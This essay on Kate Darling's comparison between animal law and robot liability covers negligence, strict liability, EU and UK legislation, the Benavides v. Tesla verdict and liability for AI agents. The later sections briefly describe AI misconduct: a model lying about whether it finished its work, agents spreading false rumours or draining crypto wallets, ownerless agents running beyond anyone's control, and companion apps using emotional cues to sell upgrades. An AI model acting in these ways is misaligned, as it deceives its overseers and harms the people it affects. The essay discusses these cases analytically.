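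Disclosure could even shift the cost away from the companies that Darling most wants to hold responsible. The owner of a Babylonian ox became liable once he had been warned about it. If a court applied this known-danger rule to robot lawnmowers, and a mower's manual said that it sometimes fails to notice small children, a householder who read the manual would know of the danger and be strictly liable for it. To prevent this, the law would also have to require makers to design the mower more safely where they reasonably could. Animal law has no such rule because nobody designed the ox.

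Licensing robot owners raises the problem of defining a robot. In an author's note, Darling describes a workshop at which fairly tech-savvy colleagues could not agree on which of their household devices were robots. They hesitated to call a dishwasher one, even though it performs tasks on its own. Darling decided not to define the word, and explained that the book is mainly about physical robots, although much of it applies to AI more broadly. A legislature that wants to license robot owners has to decide whether a dishwasher counts, or else avoid the word and license the owners of, say, any self-moving machine above a certain weight that operates in a public place.

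### The escaped tiger

Selinger (2021) interviewed Darling for the online magazine OneZero in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*. She told him that holding a runaway robot responsible is as absurd as holding a tiger responsible after a zookeeper negligently lets it escape.

The word "negligently" makes this an easy case, because a keeper who forgets to lock the cage is liable under almost any rule. But under the common law, he is also liable if he locked the cage, checked it, and lost the tiger because of a hidden crack in the bolt. The example therefore does not show what Darling thinks should happen when a robot's maker has been careful.

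Suppose a firm tests a delivery robot thoroughly for a year and then puts it on the streets, where it learns a shortcut through a playground and breaks a girl's wrist. Under the tiger rule the firm must pay, but under a negligence rule it may owe her nothing.

Darling did not tell either Selinger or Science Friday whether she prefers strict liability or negligence, and there is some evidence for each. She is concerned with harm that nobody anticipated, and she does not want companies to avoid responsibility by blaming the robot. These concerns suggest strict liability, because a careful firm can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it could not have foreseen what the robot did. But licences and training courses are meant to make people take care, which fits a negligence standard, and the zookeeper in her example was negligent.

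Darling may want both strict liability for the robots most like tigers and negligence for those most like cows. This would fit her preference for varied rules, but she would then have to answer Asaro's question of how to tell which robots belong in which group.

Strict liability would not settle whether anyone is to blame, either. Darling discusses responsibility and accountability without separating payment from blame, and her argument is much stronger for payment than for blame. Matthias could accept every rule of animal law and still say that nobody is to blame for the girl's broken wrist.

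### How far Darling takes the comparison

Darling does not claim that robots and animals are the same. InsideHook quotes a line from the book in which she denies that the law should treat robots "exactly like animals". She writes in her introduction that animals are alive and can feel, whereas robots "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender".

Darling had earlier used the comparison with animals to argue, in 2011, as Selinger recalls, that the law might protect lifelike robots from abuse because people who got used to mistreating them might become crueller to one another. Her argument about responsibility instead concerns what robots do to people, and it would hold even if nobody minded robots being mistreated.

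Darling also wrote in 2021 that animals handle unexpected situations more easily than any machine. Where this is true, operators should have to supervise robots more closely than riders supervise horses. A horse will usually refuse to walk off the end of a pier, but a robot with a bad map might drive into the water.

Finally, she stresses that companies build robots and, as ZDNet puts it, have their own agendas. This affects who is likely to know that a robot is dangerous. The owner of an ox learned of its habits by watching it or from his neighbours, and the breeder might never hear of them. With a robot, the maker may know more than the owner. If a robot vacuum cleaner trips people on the stairs in forty homes, each household knows of one accident, while the maker may have forty complaints. A known-danger rule for robots would then often make the maker liable before the owner.

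## How the argument has fared since 2021

Most people who have written about *The New Breed* accept that humans should be held responsible for what robots do, but they are less sure that the history of animals is a good guide to assigning that responsibility.

### Reviews of the book

The short reviews contain little about liability. Publishers Weekly called the book "upbeat if inconsistent" and criticized mainly its digressions. In Times Higher Education, Marinetto (2021) welcomed the animal analogy and quoted Darling's advice to blame "company decisions driven by unbridled corporate capitalism" instead of robots. Cibralic (2022), in Essays in Philosophy, found her arguments stimulating but "not always persuasive". Turnbull (2022), in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, read Darling as describing robots as a new kind of thing with a different kind of agency, not as substitute people.

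Grommé and colleagues liked the ancient rules on oxen because these suggest a lasting duty of care, and a robot's maker could have a similar duty after the sale. But they described people's histories with animals as "often-flawed" and asked whether an approach built on those histories would turn out well.

This worry also applies to liability law, though they did not discuss it there. The open-range rule favoured ranchers, and German law favours farmers over pet owners. Such rules reflect who had influence as well as what was fair. A city that copied the open-range rule for delivery robots might leave pedestrians to protect themselves because delivery firms had arrived early and lobbied well.

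Grommé and colleagues also asked whether Darling's attention to context leads to moral relativism. The question matters less for liability than for ethics in general, because legal rules can differ from place to place and still be clear. England and Colorado, for example, have different rules on stray cattle, and farmers can look up the ones that apply to them.

Lastly, they criticise Darling for using examples from many cultures mainly to show that people everywhere treat animals in similar ways. They wanted more attention to the differences, and pointed to New Zealand's 2017 law on the Whanganui River, which draws on Māori beliefs. That law made the river a legal person, with liabilities as well as rights, and two people act on its behalf. The example is more awkward for Darling than Grommé and colleagues suggest, because it shows that a parliament can give legal liabilities to something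 that is not human without implying that it can be blamed for harm.

### Who can prevent the harm

None of these reviewers worked out what would happen if owners had to pay for injuries caused by their robots, as they do for those caused by their dogs. In an invented example, 10,000 shops each own one delivery robot of the same model. Every year, one robot in 1,000 injures someone, and each injury costs $50,000. That makes ten injuries and $500,000 a year, or $50 per owner. Each owner could prevent injuries by its own robot by supervising it, which would cost $200 a year. The maker could prevent all the injuries with a one-time software fix costing $100,000.

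| Rule | Who bears the cost of the injuries | Effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner strictly liable, as under a dog-bite statute | The owners, about $50 each a year | None, because supervision costs more than it saves |
| Owner liable only for negligence | The victims | None |
| Maker strictly liable | The maker, until it fixes the software | The maker pays for the fix and the injuries stop |

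Under the negligence rule, the victims get nothing because the owners have not been careless. One common test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions as a debated definition, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Each owner would have had to spend $200 to avoid an expected loss of $50. The maker would be negligent under the same test, because it could have spent $100,000 to avoid losses of $500,000 a year. Even a fix that prevented only one injury in five would recover its cost within a year.

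The dog-bite rule makes sense for dogs because the owner is usually best able to prevent a bite. But a robot's manufacturer, unlike a dog breeder, can change how its products behave after selling them by updating their software.

Owners could still get the fix by contract. The fix would cost each owner $10 and save them $50 a year, but 10,000 shopkeepers cannot easily negotiate together, and most will never see an accident. A single delivery firm that owned the whole fleet would see ten accidents a year and could refuse to buy more robots until the maker fixed them. The case against making owners pay is therefore much weaker for large fleets. An insurer that covered all the shops would also notice the pattern, and could charge less for updated robots or sue the maker to recover its payouts.

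A court could instead divide the cost. If the maker had to pay 33%, it would owe $165,000 a year and would still have good reason to fix the software. At 10%, it would owe only $50,000 a year, and the fix would take two years to pay for itself.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, the legal scholar Kyle Logue offers a test for when a business should pay for harm its product causes, even without a defect or carelessness. Logue asks what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails the test because a market crash hits all its clients at once, which insurers cannot easily cover. Ordinary robot collisions on pavements pass, but a faulty update that sent 10,000 robots into the road on the same afternoon would be harder to insure.

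*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson 2026) opposes strict liability for all AI, which would extend the standard for lion tamers to every system. An AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot, and Henderson argues that negligence and product liability are flexible enough to account for the difference. A special rule for AI would also divide tort law into two systems. For example, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would recover without proving fault, while one hit by a human driver would have to prove it. Darling also wants different rules for different robots, so the objection applies to strict liability for all robots, not to her view.

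### What legislators and courts did

Meanwhile, lawmakers in Europe and a jury in Florida faced similar questions. None of the four measures and cases below relies on animal law.

| Law or case | Position in early December 2026 | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Mainly the maker, for defects |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | Would have helped victims sue careless makers and operators |
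| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024, with full operation planned for 2027 | The company behind the self-driving system, or a licensed operator |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict of August 2025 upheld in February 2026, appeal pending | Maker 33%, driver the rest |

The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it was defective. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, or the lack of a safety update, within the maker's control. The parents of the child whom Matthias's robot dog injured could therefore claim from the maker without proving carelessness. They would still have to show that the dog was less safe than people are entitled to expect, although a court may presume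 this if the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. Some of the responsibility gap remains, because the maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

The proposed AI Liability Directive covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the harm. The European Commission dropped it because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against a careless owner or operator still depend mostly on each country's own law.

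Britain's rules come closest to what Darling wanted for drivers. Under the 2024 Act, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. The company responsible for the system answers to the regulator instead. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties, under a scheme much like the operator licences Darling proposed. A 2018 Act generally makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then lets it claim from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the owner failed.

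*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a car that still needed a driver's attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation against the company, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, and the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026.

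Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Several groups supported its appeal in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and gives the Chamber's objection that the verdict expands product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features.

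Darling had feared that drivers would take the blame for accidents like this. The jury gave the driver most of the responsibility, but it also held Tesla partly responsible. Because punitive damages are meant to punish, the jury was assigning blame as well as cost. The case differed from the situation that worried Matthias, because everyone knew that drivers might stop paying attention, and the argument was over what Tesla should have done about it.

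### Dogs, wolves and AI agents

Since 2025, much of the legal debate has moved from robots to AI agents. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, has applied the animal analogy to them most directly. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning whether a responsible person controls them.

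| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Has a clear owner** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot promises a discount | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| **Has no clear owner** | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

A Canadian case from 2024 would have suited Darling's argument. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline negligent, without relying on animal law.

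The agents that Weinstock compares to wolves are a harder problem. He expects thousands of agents to give one another tasks, until nobody can trace a harm to a person. Other agents, like stray dogs, may keep running after their owners have forgotten them. He suggests that the law may eventually need to let people sue an agent directly, through some form of legal personhood. Weinstock reaches this solution by comparing machines with animals, although Darling rejected it.

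His argument works only if the agent has no owner, not just one who is hard to find. Unlike a wolf, which can feed itself, an agent runs on computers that somebody has to pay for. Even if it pays for them with its own cryptocurrency, a court can take the money without making the agent a legal person. American courts have long heard cases against property whose owner is absent or unknown. In one from 1828, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, the judges did not think the wine itself had done anything wrong.

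Weinstock's practical suggestions do not depend on personhood. A bank could turn away any agent without a digital collar that identifies its owner, and a shop might let agents browse but not buy. He takes inspiration from England's Charter of the Forest of 1217, which covered dogs in royal forests. To prevent harm to the king's deer, it required owners in some areas to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot, and fined them three shillings if they did not.

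Desai (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from software engineering, and objects to governing software with rules made for humans. In most online services, a program sends requests to a server, and the server decides which to carry out. A bank's server can refuse any transfer above $500, whatever the agent has been told to do. Desai thinks such controls are arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human agent. They work like fences, and if websites alone had to build them, the internet would have an open-range rule. A small charity with a badly protected website would then bear the losses caused by other people's stray agents.

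Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes adapting the Animals Act but identifies a problem with doing so. An AI agent may show no sign of danger before it causes harm, and the paper concludes that a user who knew of no danger would not be liable. That conclusion relies on the Act's known-danger rule, which covers only animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. A legislature could avoid the problem by classing some agents as a dangerous species, though it would then have to decide which ones.

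Krook is mostly concerned with crime, where he sees a large responsibility gap. He considers four possible culprits in each of five scenarios, and finds the party not liable in nine of the 20 combinations. This count makes the gap look bigger than it is, because five of the 20 concern the AI agent itself, which cannot commit a crime under current law.

Other scholars prefer to compare AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf, such as estate agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds agency law helpful in deciding when those who design, deploy or supervise an AI agent should be liable. But agency law, too, may require the harm to be foreseeable, which is a poor fit for unpredictable software. It also expects more of specialists, so a medical agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot that answered the same question. Large companies might then avoid building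 medical agents and leave the work to firms that would do it worse.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises as "technological exceptionalism" the assumption that AI is so unpredictable that existing liability law is inadequate. Darling made much the same complaint about robots, which she compared with animals, but Herbosch compares the imperfect decisions of AI with those of humans.

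### Machines that understand instructions

The agents in these papers can do things that no animal can. A good sheepdog follows a few dozen commands, while a person can tell an agent to plan a conference within a budget, or leave it for a day to rewrite a company's accounting software.

This matters for liability because an agent can defame someone or sign a bad contract, while the law of animals mostly concerns bites, trampled people and eaten crops. The user's instructions also matter. If someone tells an agent to sell a car for the best price and it lies about the mileage, a court has to decide whether the instruction covered lying. The law of human agents has dealt with such questions for centuries.

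Users also see less of what their agents do. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that a user can read an email drafted by a model before deciding what to do with it, whereas agents such as OpenClaw run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages themselves. The paper also describes Moltbook, a social network for agents that claimed more than a million registered accounts. A user who is asleep while an agent holds hundreds of conversations cannot watch it the way an owner can watch a dog in a park.

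The hardest question for Darling is whether machines that run on language models are still as blameless as animals. A language model can explain at length why it is wrong to kill a child, which a pig cannot understand. Krook describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that the law should require AI agents to obey it because they can in some sense understand it, a reason that would not apply to pigs.

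One reply is that capability alone does not make a machine a moral agent. A model might write a thoughtful essay on honesty and then lie about whether it had finished its work, so the essay is weak evidence that it acts on moral reasons. Krook goes further and compares AI agents with psychopaths, who he says cannot be punished because they feel no guilt. The comparison weakens his argument, since courts regularly convict and imprison psychopaths.

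His better argument against punishing agents is that a model runs as many copies, whereas the court at Savigny had only one sow and six piglets to consider. If the authorities shut down one copy, its user can open a new chat and start again. If they ban the whole model, they also punish all the copies that did nothing wrong.

Even if a machine became a moral agent, the people behind it could still be held responsible. Employers pay for much of the harm their employees do at work, although the employees are moral agents and can also be blamed. More capable machines therefore weaken the comparison with animals more than they weaken Darling's conclusion that people should pay.

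Darling could also reply that she was writing mainly about physical robots, whose embodiment, in a line Marinetto quotes, has "some pretty unique effects". A delivery robot that understands English can still knock someone over, so the law on heavy animals in public places is still relevant. But this reply only partly works, because she has continued to compare AI with animals.

Darling has been cautious about where AI is going. In *Kate Darling, robot expert*, a 2023 El País interview, she told Pérez Colomé that "it's all so speculative". In a later lecture at Duke University, reported by Duke Sanford, she called comparing artificial intelligence with human intelligence "the wrong analogy" and again suggested animals instead. By then she was leading a research team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute.

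Her later comments on responsibility concern companies and do not rely on the comparison with animals. BBC Science Focus' page *Dr Kate Darling* summarises a column in which she argued that people should blame an AI's creators for the needlessly sexualised avatars it made. At Duke she called for regulation of companion apps, some of which have used emotional cues to sell upgrades. Such an app is doing what its maker intends, whereas the law on oxen and dogs mostly deals with animals that act against their owners' wishes.
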